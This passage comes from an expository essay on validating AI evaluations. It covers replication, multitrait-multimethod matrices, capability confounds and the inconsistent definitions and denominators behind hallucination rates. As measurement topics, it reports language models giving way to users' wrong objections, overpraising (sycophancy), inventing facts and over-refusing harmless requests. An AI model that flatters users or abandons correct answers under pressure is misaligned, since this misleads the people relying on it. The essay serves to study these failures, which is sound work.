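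The models may be related. Developers release families of models in several sizes, and sometimes train one model on the output of another. Suppose the five ranked models are three sizes from one family and two from another, and in each family the larger model always scores better on any test. Then only 10 of the 120 orders are possible. An identical ranking would raise the reader's probability to about 0.83 rather than 0.98, even though both papers can accurately report testing five models.

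Selective publication can produce agreement even when the individual studies have no flaws. If ten teams look for a new failure with ten different tests, three find it, and only those three write papers, every published study will have found the failure. Research on failures is especially prone to this, because a team that tries to demonstrate one and doesn't find it may feel that it has nothing to publish. The effect is strongest on agreement that a failure exists, since the missing studies are the ones that would have disagreed.

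### Three ways to repeat a study

How much a repeated result proves also depends on what the second team kept from the first study. Lykken distinguishes three kinds of replication, using a study by the psychologist Sapolsky as an example. Sapolsky had reported that 19 of 31 psychiatric patients who saw frogs in Rorschach inkblots had eating disorders, compared with 5 of 31 who saw no frogs.

Literal replication repeats everything exactly. The closest Sapolsky could come would be to test more patients at the same hospital. In operational replication, a different investigator follows the published method, which tests whether it lists everything that matters. Lykken's example is Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but failed when investigators left out its trainer. The horse needed to see its trainer, which nobody had listed as a condition. In constructive replication, the second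 investigator deliberately avoids the first team's methods. They receive only the claim that patients who see frogs have more eating problems, and decide independently how to choose patients and measure eating. Psychologists now usually call this conceptual replication.

For the reversal study, a literal replication would rerun the team's code on the same model versions. An operational replication would rebuild the test from the paper, and might fail because the paper omitted an instruction that the models received before each conversation. A constructive replication would start with only the sentence "models abandon correct answers when users object".

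Lykken values constructive replication most because it also tests whether the original methods were valid. He argues that an experiment that replicates only operationally has shown something, but not necessarily the relation between constructs that its author claimed.

### Sixty-four designs for five hypotheses

In *Crowdsourcing Hypothesis Tests*, Landy, Jia and colleagues (2020) used constructive replication on a large scale to test five hypotheses about moral judgment, negotiation and prejudice. Each hypothesis had support from one study that was unpublished when the project began. Fifteen research teams contributed 64 sets of materials, 12 or 13 for each hypothesis, including those from the original studies. The teams designing new studies received each hypothesis as a neutral question and didn't see one another's work. About 7,500 people completed the studies, and the researchers then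 ran them all again with about 7,500 more.

The computer assigned each participant at random to one design per hypothesis, which is the project's main strength. All the designs for a hypothesis drew on the same pool of people, so differences between their results that are too large to be chance are almost certainly due to the designs rather than to differences between the participants.

The table gives the results from the first sample. The first four averages are differences measured in standard deviations, and the last is a correlation. A positive figure supports the original finding. The spread is the estimated standard deviation of the true effects across designs, after allowing for chance.

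| Hypothesis | Average effect | Spread across designs |
|---|---|---|
| People report having automatic prejudices | 0.07 | 0.53 |
| Extreme first offers in a negotiation reduce trust | 1.04 | 0.78 |
| People morally praise those who work without needing the money | 0.33 | 0.30 |
| Breaking a league's drug rules counts for more than breaking the law | 0.07 | 0.20 |
| People who judge by moral rules, not consequences, are happier | 0.06 | 0.10 |

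Different designs produced statistically significant effects in opposite directions for four of the five hypotheses in the first sample and three of the five in the second. Even the narrowest range of effects in either sample, for the drug rules hypothesis in the second, ran from −0.37 to 0.26, so one team could have reported that league rules matter more and another that the law does. Across both samples, Landy and colleagues found overall support only for the hypotheses about extreme offers and needless work.

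Each design, by contrast, gave similar results when the researchers ran it again. The effects in the two samples correlated at 0.92, although they were generally somewhat smaller the second time. When the researchers combined both samples, all five original findings held up with their original materials, including the three that failed overall. A reader who saw only repeats of one design could easily conclude, wrongly, that this stability supported the hypothesis.

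Low-quality designs don't explain the spread. Outside scientists rated how informative each design was, and dropping the 18 that scored below 5 out of 10 left the results much the same. No team was consistently better at producing large effects. Scientists who saw only the materials could predict, with some success, which designs would support a given hypothesis, so a design's effect on its result is at least partly predictable.

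The project studied people answering short online surveys, so its figures don't carry over to language models, but its lesson for reading a literature does. When the average effect is near zero and the designs scatter widely on both sides, two designs picked at random will find effects in the same direction about half the time, so a reader learns very little from finding two such papers in agreement. The disagreements in this project were visible because Landy and colleagues had committed to publishing every design's results.

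### What a failed replication leaves open

Suppose the reversal team's result holds up, but a second team, starting only from the claim that models give way to users, builds the hint test and finds that models almost never adopt a wrong hint. The claim may be false, perhaps because most of the reversals were abandoned guesses. Or the claim may be true and the hint test may measure something else. The second team's result fits both explanations because the team changed the task, the timing of the pressure and the scoring at once.

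The prejudice hypothesis in Landy and colleagues' project shows how hard the choice can be. On average, participants agreed with the original statements, one of which began "Although I don't necessarily agree with them, I sometimes have prejudiced feelings", but not with the other teams' questions. Landy and colleagues suspect that the word "sometimes", and the pairing of prejudice with a lack of intention, led people to agree, which would make the original finding partly a product of its wording. A defender of that finding could answer that the original statements described occasional unwanted feelings and that the other teams asked about something stronger.

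A mismatch is also weaker evidence than a match. In the Bayesian example, an identical ranking of five models raised the probability of a shared construct from 0.5 to 0.98, assuming that unrelated tests would rank the models at random. Different rankings lower the probability only to about 0.34, because noise would make the rankings differ half the time even if the construct were shared.

This ambiguity can protect a claim from evidence. Landy and colleagues note that researchers may dismiss a failed conceptual replication, or leave it unpublished, because they can blame the change of method. If researchers count every success as convergence and every failure as a different construct, no result can count against the claim. Lykken's view is stricter. If he couldn't confirm the frog finding with his own measure of eating problems, he would conclude that Sapolsky had not established a fact about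 eating disorders in general. By the same reasoning, if a second method fails to confirm that "language models are sycophantic", either the original finding was wrong or the word covers more than one behaviour, and in both cases the broad claim has not been established.

Stegenga argues that such conflicts are normal in science and that appeals to varied evidence are least useful when they occur. He distinguishes inconsistent results, which contradict each other, from incongruous ones, which are expressed in such different terms that nobody can tell whether they conflict. His example is how influenza spreads. When he wrote, clinicians' experience and outbreak patterns suggested that it spread through close contact, while mathematical models and some animal studies suggested that it spread through the air. Health officials had to choose masks for hospital staff without an agreed way to weigh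 this evidence. The two sycophancy benchmarks that put Gemini at opposite ends of their rankings are inconsistent about which model is worst, while a 30% reversal rate and an average overpraise of two points on a ten-point scale are incongruous.

Kuorikoski and Marchionni agree that without a principled way to weigh conflicting evidence, the rational response is to suspend judgment, at least for a time. To make progress, they suggest varying one feature of a method at a time. This rules out fewer errors at once than switching to an entirely different method, but it is more useful after a disagreement because it can show which difference in method changes the result. The two teams studying whether models give way to a user's wrong suggestion could start with the same questions and models. They could then move only the suggestion, from before the model's answer to after it, and see whether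 the failure returns.

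## Can scores across many models show that two tests share a construct?

Suppose the reversal team and the praise team test the same 50 models. They can then calculate the correlation between the two sets of scores, which is 1 if the scores rise together in a straight line, 0 if they have no such relationship and −1 if one falls in a straight line as the other rises. A high correlation could mean that both tests measure sycophancy, but it could also mean that both teams used judges with the same bias, or that larger models do better on almost any test. Researchers can often tell these explanations apart, but they need more than a single correlation to do so.

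### The multitrait-multimethod matrix

Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, start from the premise that every test score depends on both what is being measured and how it is measured. They cite Edward Thorndike's finding that ratings of teachers' intelligence correlated 0.63 with ratings of their voices. Thorndike blamed the halo effect, in which a rater with a good overall impression gives high marks for everything. But intelligent teachers might really have better voices, and the ratings alone couldn't show which explanation was right.

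Their solution is to measure at least two traits, each by at least two methods, and to put every correlation in one table. They then apply four criteria:

1. Two methods of measuring the same trait should correlate clearly above zero.
2. That correlation should be higher than the correlations between different traits measured by different methods.
3. It should also be higher than the correlations between different traits measured by the same method.
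4. The traits should relate to each other in the same pattern whichever methods the researcher uses.

The first criterion requires convergent evidence, and the other three require discriminant evidence. The table below applies all four to two failures: giving way to the user and inventing facts. Some of the tests are multiple-choice. In the open tests, a simulated user talks freely with the model, and an LLM judge scores the conversation. Higher scores mean more failure, and all the numbers are invented. The figures in brackets are reliabilities, which measure how closely a test's scores agree when the test is repeated.

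| | Gives way, multiple choice | Invents facts, multiple choice | Gives way, open | Invents facts, open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives way, multiple choice | (0.85) | | | |
| Invents facts, multiple choice | 0.35 | (0.80) | | |
| Gives way, open | 0.60 | 0.25 | (0.75) | |
| Invents facts, open | 0.20 | 0.55 | 0.40 | (0.70) |

The two tests of giving way correlate at 0.60 and the two tests of inventing facts at 0.55, so both pairs meet the first criterion. Both figures exceed the correlations between different failures measured by different methods (0.20 and 0.25), which meets the second. They also exceed the correlations between different failures measured by the same method (0.35 and 0.40), which meets the third. The fourth can't be checked with only two failures, because each combination of methods gives only one relationship between failures. To check it, the team would need to add another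 failure, such as poor use of long inputs.

Even in this favourable case, different failures correlate more strongly when they share a method (0.35 to 0.40) than when they don't (0.20 to 0.25). If the tests are about equally reliable, that gap is a rough sign of a method effect.

The same four tests could also have produced this table:

| | Gives way, multiple choice | Invents facts, multiple choice | Gives way, open | Invents facts, open |
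|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives way, multiple choice | (0.85) | | | |
| Invents facts, multiple choice | 0.65 | (0.80) | | |
| Gives way, open | 0.25 | 0.25 | (0.75) | |
| Invents facts, open | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.70 | (0.70) |

The correlation of 0.70 between the two open tests probably comes from their shared method. If the judge treats long, warm replies as suspect, for example, a chatty model will score badly on both. The two tests of giving way correlate at only 0.25 and the two tests of inventing facts at 0.20, and with 50 models neither figure is clearly different from zero. A team that ran only the open tests would not have this evidence against a common cause, and might conclude that giving way and inventing facts both come from an urge to please.

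Campbell and Fiske found this problem throughout the psychology of their time. In one study of 57 people, attitudes to bosses as assessed by interviewers correlated at 0.64 with attitudes to fathers assessed the same way, but at −0.10 with attitudes to bosses on a checklist. The first correlation on its own would have seemed to confirm a general attitude to authority.

Two clearly different methods are enough for minimal convergent evidence, but discriminant evidence is never complete, because a test can only be distinguished from the traits included in the table. Each method must also be paired with more than one trait. *Coordinates of Capability* (Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues, 2026) proposes a multitrait-multimethod framework for language models, but its table pairs each way of altering a prompt with only one trait, so a matrix built that way couldn't show whether a method makes different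 traits look alike.

### Method effects in scores from language models

Real benchmarks show signs of the same problem. Desai and colleagues, who found in a study of 53 models that the bias benchmark BBQ tracks reasoning, also tested whether the correlation between two benchmarks across models depended more on a shared concept or a shared scoring format. They used benchmarks of reasoning, comprehension and refusal. When they distinguished three formats, a shared format had about twice the weight of a shared concept (0.275 against 0.138). When they distinguished only between scoring by LLM judges and all other scoring, the weight of format rose to 0.526 and that of concept fell to −0.058.

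The benchmarks do not combine every concept with every format, so this analysis can't separate the two as cleanly as a full matrix would. But a second comparison supports the same conclusion, since scores for gender bias and racial bias from one benchmark agreed more closely than scores for gender bias from different benchmarks.

Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, compared three measures of the same tendencies: models' answers to a questionnaire about themselves, LLM judges' ratings of their replies, and human ratings of a sample of those replies. For responsiveness, roughly how well a model adapts to and engages with the user, the questionnaire correlated at 0.53 with the LLM judges' ratings but only 0.18 with the human ratings. The questionnaire answers and the LLM judges' ratings may both reflect an idea of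 a good assistant that people don't share. The evidence is weak, because the difference between the two correlations only just reached statistical significance (p = 0.04) and 25 models were too few to rule out a single common factor. The LLM judges and humans differed more clearly on verbosity, where the judges' ratings correlated with word count at 0.87 and the human ratings at 0.44.

Researchers who use language models as measuring instruments seldom check for such effects. In *Validating LLMs in social science*, Desai, Card and Jacobs (2026) searched 2,143 papers from leading social science journals and found 27 that used a language model to measure a social concept, mostly by labelling text. These papers contained 50 measurement tasks. The chart of results shows convergent evidence for 38 of them (the text gives 39), usually a comparison with human labels. Other kinds of evidence were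 rare, and eight tasks had no reported validation. Of the other 42, 28 had only one kind of evidence.

Some of the comparisons were weak. One set of labels covered 68,000 posts, but researchers checked it against human labels for only 50. In eight tasks, researchers compared the model with an off-the-shelf tool, such as a program that counts emotional words, and in six of those they hadn't checked that the tool worked for their purpose. The review excluded papers about models' own behaviour, so its figures do not describe research on AI failures. But an LLM judge that scores flattery does much the same job as a model that labels posts, and needs the same checks.

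### Correcting for unreliable scores

Random error makes correlations look weaker than they are. If a model's score would change noticeably in a second run, the score can't line up perfectly with anything else. Charles Spearman published a correction for this in 1904:

r(true) = r(observed) / √(reliability 1 × reliability 2)

Suppose two tests correlate at 0.42 and have reliabilities of 0.6 and 0.7. Dividing the correlation by the square root of the product of the reliabilities, √(0.6 × 0.7) ≈ 0.65, gives a corrected correlation of about 0.65. The two tests therefore agree considerably better than the raw correlation suggests.

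The correction assumes that the errors in the two tests are random and unrelated. It can't remove a bias that both tests share. If a shared judge has inflated the observed correlation, the correction will inflate it further. It also depends on good estimates of reliability. If both reliabilities in the example were 0.4, the result would be 1.05, which is impossible for a true correlation.

In Contreras, models' self-reported verbosity correlated at 0.40 with human ratings. Those ratings had a reliability of only 0.31, and correcting for that unreliability raised the correlation to 0.71. But the 95% interval around the original 0.40 ran from −0.18 to 0.70. The correction multiplies the whole interval, so it remains just as uncertain whether there is any relationship. Human ratings of caution were twice as reliable (0.62), yet their correlation with self-report was still slightly negative after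 correction. Unreliable ratings therefore don't explain why models' descriptions of their own caution failed to match what people saw.

### Capability as a hidden common cause

Researchers can allow for differences in capability with a partial correlation, which estimates how closely two tests would agree among equally capable models. Suppose two tests of different failures correlate at 0.70 with each other, and each correlates at 0.80 with a general capability score. Capability alone would produce a correlation of 0.64 between them (0.80 × 0.80). The calculation divides what is left over by the share of variance that capability doesn't explain:

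(0.70 − 0.64) / (1 − 0.64) = 0.06 / 0.36 ≈ 0.17

Controlling for capability reduces the correlation from 0.70 to 0.17. The remaining 0.17 may be an artifact of random error in the capability score. If the score's reliability is 0.9, correcting for that error brings the partial correlation to about −0.04.

Holding capability fixed can also hide a real shared cause. If patchy knowledge causes a model both to abandon correct answers and to invent facts, knowledge is the shared cause the researchers are looking for. Controlling for a capability score based on knowledge tests would remove it from the comparison. Researchers therefore have to decide whether capability is a nuisance or part of the explanation before they hold it fixed.

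In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) combined the scores of 26 chat models on 12 ability benchmarks into a single capability score. They then correlated it with the models' scores on safety tests, where higher always meant safer. They concluded that around half of the safety benchmarks closely tracked general capability. The correlation was 0.81 for TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions. For comparison, they cite a correlation of about 0.82 between the maths sections of the SAT and the ACT, two American college entrance exams.

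Scores on the sycophancy test correlated negatively with capability, at −0.67, meaning that more capable models were more sycophantic. Given these two correlations, we would expect TruthfulQA and the sycophancy test to correlate at about −0.54 even if capability were the only thing connecting them. A researcher might then mistake the two failures for opposites.

That study's figures may not hold for current systems, because its models included Llama 2 and Mixtral and developers have since changed their training methods. The newer work by Desai and colleagues suggests that the general problem persists. In their data, benchmarks of ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour correlated more strongly with ability benchmarks than with other benchmarks of their own kind. The main findings held for models released both before and after October 2024. Desai and colleagues did not control for general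 capability, which they name as a limitation.

They also found that models that did well at refusing harmful requests tended to do badly on tests of over-refusal, which is the refusal of harmless requests that look harmful. A single tendency to refuse could produce both results. A strong negative correlation can therefore also be a sign that two tests share a construct, if researchers have a reason to expect the scores to move in opposite directions.

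### A factor model that includes size

A latent factor model estimates a few hidden factors behind many scores. It treats each score as a weighted sum of these factors plus an error specific to that test. The weights, called loadings, indicate which tests depend on which factor. If two tests load heavily on the same factor and lightly on the others, this is evidence that they share a construct.

*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, a master's thesis by Ryan Kearns at Oxford, applies this approach to 4,395 models from a public leaderboard. The scores come from 19 multiple-choice tasks in BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning and language problems. An ordinary factor model produced one dominant factor, which accounted for 72% of the variance that the factors explained and had the highest loading on 15 of the 19 tasks. This factor also tracked model size,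 usually measured by the number of parameters (a model's adjustable values), and size accounted for about 47% of its variation.

This happens because the procedure extracts the factors that best explain why scores rise and fall together. Larger models do better on most tasks, but an ordinary factor model has no separate term for size, so one of the factors captures it instead. Earlier researchers had found a similar factor and called it "artificial general ability". Kearns argues that it is mostly a proxy for size.

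His alternative, the structured capabilities model, treats size as a cause of the hidden factors and lets performance follow an S-shaped curve that starts near random guessing and flattens near a perfect score. With both changes, three factors replaced the dominant one and accounted for 41%, 36% and 14% of the explained variance. But a version with the curve and without size gave almost the same split (41%, 37% and 14%). The curve therefore seems to have broken up the dominant factor, which weakens the claim that adding size showed it to be an illusion. All three factors in the full model still tracked size to some extent.

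Adding size improved AIC and BIC, which weigh a model's fit against its complexity. It slightly worsened the measures based only on how well the model reproduces the data, although these stayed within the usual limits.

Kearns also hid each task in turn and used factors estimated from the other 18 to predict how the best-performing models would do on it. The average squared error was 1.16, compared with 1.47 for a method based on principal components, which summarise scores without allowing for test-specific error. The difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.64), and about 70% of it came from a single task.

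A more basic limit for claims about failures is that all 19 tasks measure abilities and use multiple choice. In Campbell and Fiske's terms, the data contain only one method, so a factor common to every task could partly reflect skill at multiple-choice questions. A factor model of sycophancy or hallucination would need tests in several formats.

### How much a sample of models can show

Few studies have thousands of models. Suppose a team tests 11 models and finds a correlation of 0.6 between two measures. To calculate a 95% confidence interval, statisticians convert the correlation to a scale on which its error is roughly the same size everywhere. On that scale, 0.6 becomes 0.693, and the margin of error is 1.96 divided by the square root of 8 (the number of models minus three), which is also 0.693. Converting the endpoints back to correlations gives an interval from about 0.00 to 0.88,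 so the data are consistent with anything from almost no relationship to a very strong one. With 53 models, the same correlation would have an interval from 0.39 to 0.75.

Even these intervals are too narrow if some of the models come from the same family. Desai and colleagues had 53 models from 31 families. To allow for this, they repeatedly drew whole families at random and recalculated the correlations, so that related models entered or left the sample together.

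A large sample doesn't remove the problem. An earlier study of the leaderboard Kearns used removed redundant models and kept only 591 of 3,862. Kearns kept all 4,395 models that had complete results, so his analysis rests on much less independent evidence than that many independent models would provide.

Correlations between tests also depend on the spread of scores. A test is saturated when nearly every model scores close to the maximum. The remaining differences may come mostly from luck or mistakes in the answer key, so the test will correlate with almost nothing, even if it once measured its construct well. Desai and colleagues dropped four of their 56 benchmarks because the best model scored barely higher than the middle one.

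A narrow choice of models has a similar effect. If two tests correlate at 0.70 across all available models, and a team keeps only leading models whose scores on one test are half as spread out, the expected correlation falls to about 0.44. The relationship between the tests hasn't changed, but the scores vary less. Adding very small, weak models can instead produce a high correlation that mostly reflects size. Campbell and Fiske warned that restricting the range of scores unevenly is especially misleading, because it lowers some correlations in a matrix but not others.

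### Agreement across models and within one model

None of these methods shows that two failures occur together inside a single model. Suppose three models give way on 10%, 30% and 50% of 1,000 questions, and invent facts on 10%, 30% and 50% of the same questions in a separate test. The correlation across models is perfect. But the middle model might fail both tests on the same 300 questions, or the two failures might be unrelated within the model and coincide on only about 90 questions (30% of 300). Both cases produce the same three pairs of rates, so the correlation can't distinguish one case from the other.

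A metric can measure one thing across models and another within a single model. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the probabilities a model gives and the actual outcomes. Researchers often use it to measure calibration, which means that answers given with 70% confidence are right about 70% of the time. Across chat models, Ren and colleagues found that the score correlated at 0.955 with accuracy, because its formula depends on accuracy as well as calibration. When a team compares several ways of adjusting one model's confidence, accuracy may hardly change, and differences in the Brier score can then reflect calibration alone.

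Conversely, the two failures could overlap within each model but show no correlation across models. This would happen if every model abandoned correct answers and invented facts mainly on obscure questions, while differences in training raised or lowered the two rates independently. The overlap would not prove that the failures share a mechanism, since an obscure question could lead a model to abandon a correct answer through one process and invent a fact through another.

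## Do studies of hallucination check answers against the same standard?

Studies of hallucination often check answers against different standards. To decide whether an answer is a hallucination, researchers compare it with a reference, which can be a document supplied with the question, the model's training data, or facts about the world. In *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2026) give the example of a model that reads "Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street in London" and is asked where Holmes lives. The model replies that he is fictional and has no real address. A researcher who works on summaries might call this a hallucination because it contradicts the passage, while one who tests general knowledge might call it correct.

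Liu and colleagues trace the term "hallucination" to research on machine translation in 2019, where it meant a translation unrelated to the original sentence. Researchers on summarization then used it for anything in a summary that the source document doesn't support, even if it is true. Later models often answered questions without a source document, so the term came to mean a fluent statement that is factually wrong. Some researchers now also apply it to actions by AI agents that don't fit the instructions or the agent's surroundings.

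The technical terms have also changed meaning. In a 2023 survey that Liu and colleagues cite, intrinsic hallucinations contradict the source and extrinsic ones cannot be verified from it. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) keeps both terms but defines an extrinsic hallucination as one that is inconsistent with the training data, and an intrinsic one as one that contradicts the input or lacks support in it. Counts of "extrinsic hallucinations" from two papers may therefore include different sentences. For example, a true sentence that a model adds to a summary from memory is extrinsic under the survey's definition but intrinsic under the one in *HalluLens*.

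### Two answers under three standards

Bang and colleagues separate hallucination from factuality. They count an answer as hallucinated if it is inconsistent with the input or the training data, and as non-factual if it is wrong about the world.

In the first case, a model summarizes a news article about the 2024 Olympics in Paris and adds that Paris also hosted the Games in 1924. This is true, but the article doesn't mention it. The second case comes from *HalluLens*. In December 2024, a user asks a model whose training data ends in September 2023 about the latest Summer Olympics, and it answers with the Tokyo Games of 2021. The answer fits the training data but is out of date.

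| Reference standard | "Paris also hosted in 1924" | "The latest Games were in Tokyo" |
|---|---|---|
| Supplied document | Hallucination | No verdict without a document; hallucination if a supplied article names Paris |
| Training data | Not a hallucination | Not a hallucination |
| The world | Not a hallucination | Hallucination |

A team that checks summaries against their sources would count the first answer as an error and never test the second, while a team that checks answers against current facts would do the opposite. Both teams might report a hallucination rate of 10% without having any type of error in common.

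Bang and colleagues defend their distinction on practical grounds. Training a model to decline when it is unsure reduces hallucination but doesn't teach it any new facts. Giving it current documents can correct outdated answers. A developer who looks only at a combined score can't tell which remedy the model needs.

Outsiders can rarely inspect a model's training data, so *HalluLens* relies on assumptions about what it contains. One task uses questions based on Wikipedia, on the assumption that most advanced models have trained on it. Another uses questions about things that don't exist, which the training data presumably doesn't cover. But a test of factuality would use the same answer key for the Wikipedia questions, so that task doesn't measure hallucination separately from factuality, even though the two are defined differently.

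The training-data standard is also lenient. Under *HalluLens*, a statement isn't a hallucination if any part of the training data supports it, so a model can repeat a popular myth without hallucinating.

### A definition with adjustable parts

Liu and colleagues don't choose between the standards. They propose one definition and require each study to specify three things:

1. The reference world model sets out what counts as true. It can be a document, a database, a game or the real world.
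2. The view function specifies which part of that world the model can observe.
3. The conflict policy determines which source wins if two disagree.

With these in place, a function T labels each claim in an answer true, false or unknown. In their notation, an answer *y* to an input *x* counts as a hallucination, relative to a world *W* and a policy *P*, if it contains at least one claim *c* for which T(x, c) = false.

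This lets two teams that disagree about the Tokyo answer see why. The answer is false if the reference world is December 2024 and true if it is September 2023.

The Paris answer is harder to classify because the article neither supports nor contradicts the claim that Paris hosted in 1924. The natural label is "unknown", and unknown claims don't count as hallucinations. Summarization researchers usually do count such claims as hallucinations, but to do so a team has to add a rule that anything the article leaves out is false. Liu and colleagues include such a rule in their summarization example, but it makes no difference there because both false claims contradict the article. If only one of two teams adds the rule, they could use the same reference document and still disagree about every true claim it leaves out.

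If an answer counts as a hallucination when at least one claim is false, a model that makes more claims per answer will look worse than one with the same accuracy per claim that makes fewer. For example, if each claim has a 2% chance of being false, independently of the others, an answer with 10 claims has an 18% chance of counting as a hallucination, and an answer with 50 claims has a 64% chance.

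### The choice of denominator

In Kalai and colleagues' example, a model that guessed had higher accuracy but also gave more false answers. Two hallucination rates can also rank models differently if they divide the number of wrong answers by different totals. Suppose we ask two models the same 100 questions. Model A gets 60 right and 30 wrong, and abstains on 10. Model B gets 30 right and 25 wrong, and abstains on 45.

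| Hallucination rate | Model A | Model B | Better model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers out of all questions | 30% | 25% | B |
| Wrong answers out of attempted questions | 33% | 45% | A |
| Wrong answers out of questions not answered correctly | 75% | 36% | B |

The first rate measures how often users will receive a false answer. The second indicates how far they can trust an answer once they have one. The third describes what a model does when it fails to produce the right answer, and a low rate means that it usually admits the failure.

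All three rates are in use. *SSP-Bench* (Deniz, Boshmaf and Khalil, 2026) generates new factual questions from Wikipedia and counts both correct answers and refusals as "non-hallucinated", so the remainder is the first rate. It also reports accuracy among attempted questions, which gives the second. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced a benchmark of 6,000 questions on 42 topics, which uses the third. The current page from the benchmark's operator, Artificial Analysis, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, defines the hallucination rate as incorrect answers divided by the total of incorrect answers, partial answers and questions not attempted.

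AA-Omniscience also has a headline score, which gives one point for each correct answer, minus one for each wrong answer and zero for each abstention. Model A would score 30 and model B would score 5, even though B would have a much lower hallucination rate.

The ranking can also reverse with real answers. Deniz and colleagues report that Google's Gemini 3 was wrong on 7.3% of questions and abstained on 0.1%, while Qwen3.5-4B, a much smaller model from Alibaba, was wrong on 15.0% and abstained on 10.1%. Gemini 3 is clearly better on the first two rates. On the third it would be worse, at 99% compared with 60%, because it almost never declined to answer.

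The first two rates gave nearly the same ranking in *SSP-Bench*. Deniz and colleagues found a Kendall's tau of 0.934 between the rankings, where 1 means they are identical, 0 means they are unrelated and −1 means one is the reverse of the other. But models abstained on only 2.3% of questions on average, so there were few answers on which the two formulas could differ.

Abstention matters far more on AA-Omniscience. Gemini 4 Carbon leads the current version with a score of 54 and a hallucination rate of 11%. Claude Fable 5.1 scores 46 but has the highest accuracy, at 68%. If partial answers earn no points, these figures imply that Carbon answers about 59% of the questions correctly and 5% wrongly, while Fable answers 68% correctly and 22% wrongly. Carbon has the lower rate of wrong answers on all three measures, but the gap varies widely: 5% against 22% of all questions, 7% against 24% of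 attempted questions, and 11% against about 69% of questions not answered correctly. A reader who saw only the last pair might think Fable gives false answers most of the time.

### One model, five hallucination rates

Vectara, a company that sells tools for detecting and correcting hallucinations, runs a leaderboard based on summaries. Each model is asked to summarize more than 7,700 articles, one at a time, using only the text provided. Vectara's detection model then gives each summary a score from 0 to 1, and anything below 0.5 counts as a hallucination. The calculation leaves out any article the model declines to summarize. Adding a true fact from memory would break the instructions, yet Vectara describes the leaderboard as a tool for comparing models' "factuality".

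*HalluScore* (Alansari and Luqman, 2026) tested 17 models on 827 questions in Arabic, and human annotators marked the answers. It reports separate rates for factual hallucinations, which contradict verified knowledge or invent an answer to an unanswerable question, and faithfulness hallucinations, which misinterpret the question. In other studies "faithfulness" usually means agreement with a supplied document, but these questions came without one.

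OpenAI's GPT-5 has taken all these tests. The launch announcement, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025), puts GPT-5's hallucination rate at more than three times that of the best model. It gives the best rate as 28% in one place and 26% in another.

| Measure | Answers checked against | Denominator | GPT-5's rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalluScore, faithfulness | The meaning of the question | All questions | 0.73% |
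| SSP-Bench | Facts from Wikipedia | All questions | 7.1% |
| Vectara | The supplied article | Articles summarized | Above 10% |
| HalluScore, factual | Verified facts | All questions | 25.15% |
| AA-Omniscience, 2025 | Academic and industry sources | Questions not answered correctly | About 80% or more |

These five rates are on different scales, so they neither contradict nor confirm each other.

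Even where the standard and the denominator match, the choice of questions affects the rate. HalluScore and *SSP-Bench* both check answers against facts and divide by all questions, but GPT-5's rate is more than three times higher on HalluScore. To get difficult questions, Alansari and Luqman tried 1,153 on the 17 models and discarded any that led two or fewer models to hallucinate, which left 327. They then wrote 500 more that targeted the weaknesses they had found. The 25.15% rate therefore comes from questions chosen partly because these same models got them wrong, so it is weak evidence of how often they hallucinate in ordinary use.

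### Do models that invent facts also misreport documents?

Comparing AA-Omniscience with Vectara's leaderboard could help answer this, but only if the comparison uses the same model versions. The models now leading AA-Omniscience came out long after Vectara's late-2025 announcement. Among the models of that period, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 tied for the second-lowest hallucination rate on AA-Omniscience, at 48%, far below GPT-5. Vectara reports only that both models exceeded 10%, while the leader, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, had a rate of 3.3%. A low rate on one test evidently doesn't guarantee a low rate on the other. We can't calculate a meaningful rank correlation with so few shared models and no exact figures for them from Vectara.

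A University of Hong Kong ranking gives each model separate scores for avoiding "factual" and "faithful" hallucination, with higher scores for fewer errors. OpenAI's o3 gets 49 for factual and 100 for faithful, while xAI's Grok 4 gets 71 and 80. Across the top 11 entries, the rank correlation between the two scores is 0.02.

That result is weaker than it looks. With 11 entries, the 95% interval for the correlation runs from about −0.59 to 0.61. Some entries are the same model in two modes. The list is also sorted by the average of the two scores, so models that did badly on both wouldn't be near the top, and leaving them out pushes the correlation down.

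HalluScore seems to suggest the opposite. Across its 17 models, the rank correlation between factual and faithfulness errors is 0.76. But four of the models are small systems built for Arabic, and they do badly on nearly everything. Without them, the correlation falls to 0.50, with a 95% interval from about −0.07 to 0.82. The top of the faithfulness ranking also depends on very few errors. GPT-5's faithfulness error rate of 0.73% is six answers out of 827. Qwen3-235B, one of Alibaba's larger models, also misread six questions, although its factual error rate was 59% and GPT-5's was 25%.

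Neither dataset is enough to establish whether the two kinds of error tend to occur together. HalluScore's faithfulness errors also aren't errors about documents, so the two correlations may involve different pairs of errors.

### Misconceptions and guesses

Tests that use the same reference standard can still rank models differently. TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions, and SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, both check answers against facts about the world. Deniz and colleagues compared each test's ranking of models with the ranking from the new questions in *SSP-Bench*. The SimpleQA ranking matched the new one fairly well (tau = 0.695), which means that the two agree on which of two models is better about 85% of the time. The TruthfulQA ranking matched it only weakly, and the correlation is not statistically significant (tau = 0.289, p = 0.079). Those two rankings agree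 on about 64% of pairs, when chance would give 50%.

Deniz and colleagues conclude that TruthfulQA measures something distinct from factual recall. That is plausible, because a model can get an obscure date wrong after learning too little about it, and repeat a popular myth because the myth was common in its training data. But Bang and colleagues found that TruthfulQA was saturated because it had leaked into training data, and that some of its official answers were wrong. Either problem could also explain a low correlation between TruthfulQA and tests of factual recall.

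Ganesh, Shokri and Farnadi (2026), in *Rethinking Hallucinations*, instead examine whether a model makes the same mistake each time. They put multiple-choice questions to 16 models and varied the prompt without changing the question, for example by shuffling the options. Different prompts produced about the same overall accuracy but different answers to individual questions, a result they call prompt multiplicity.

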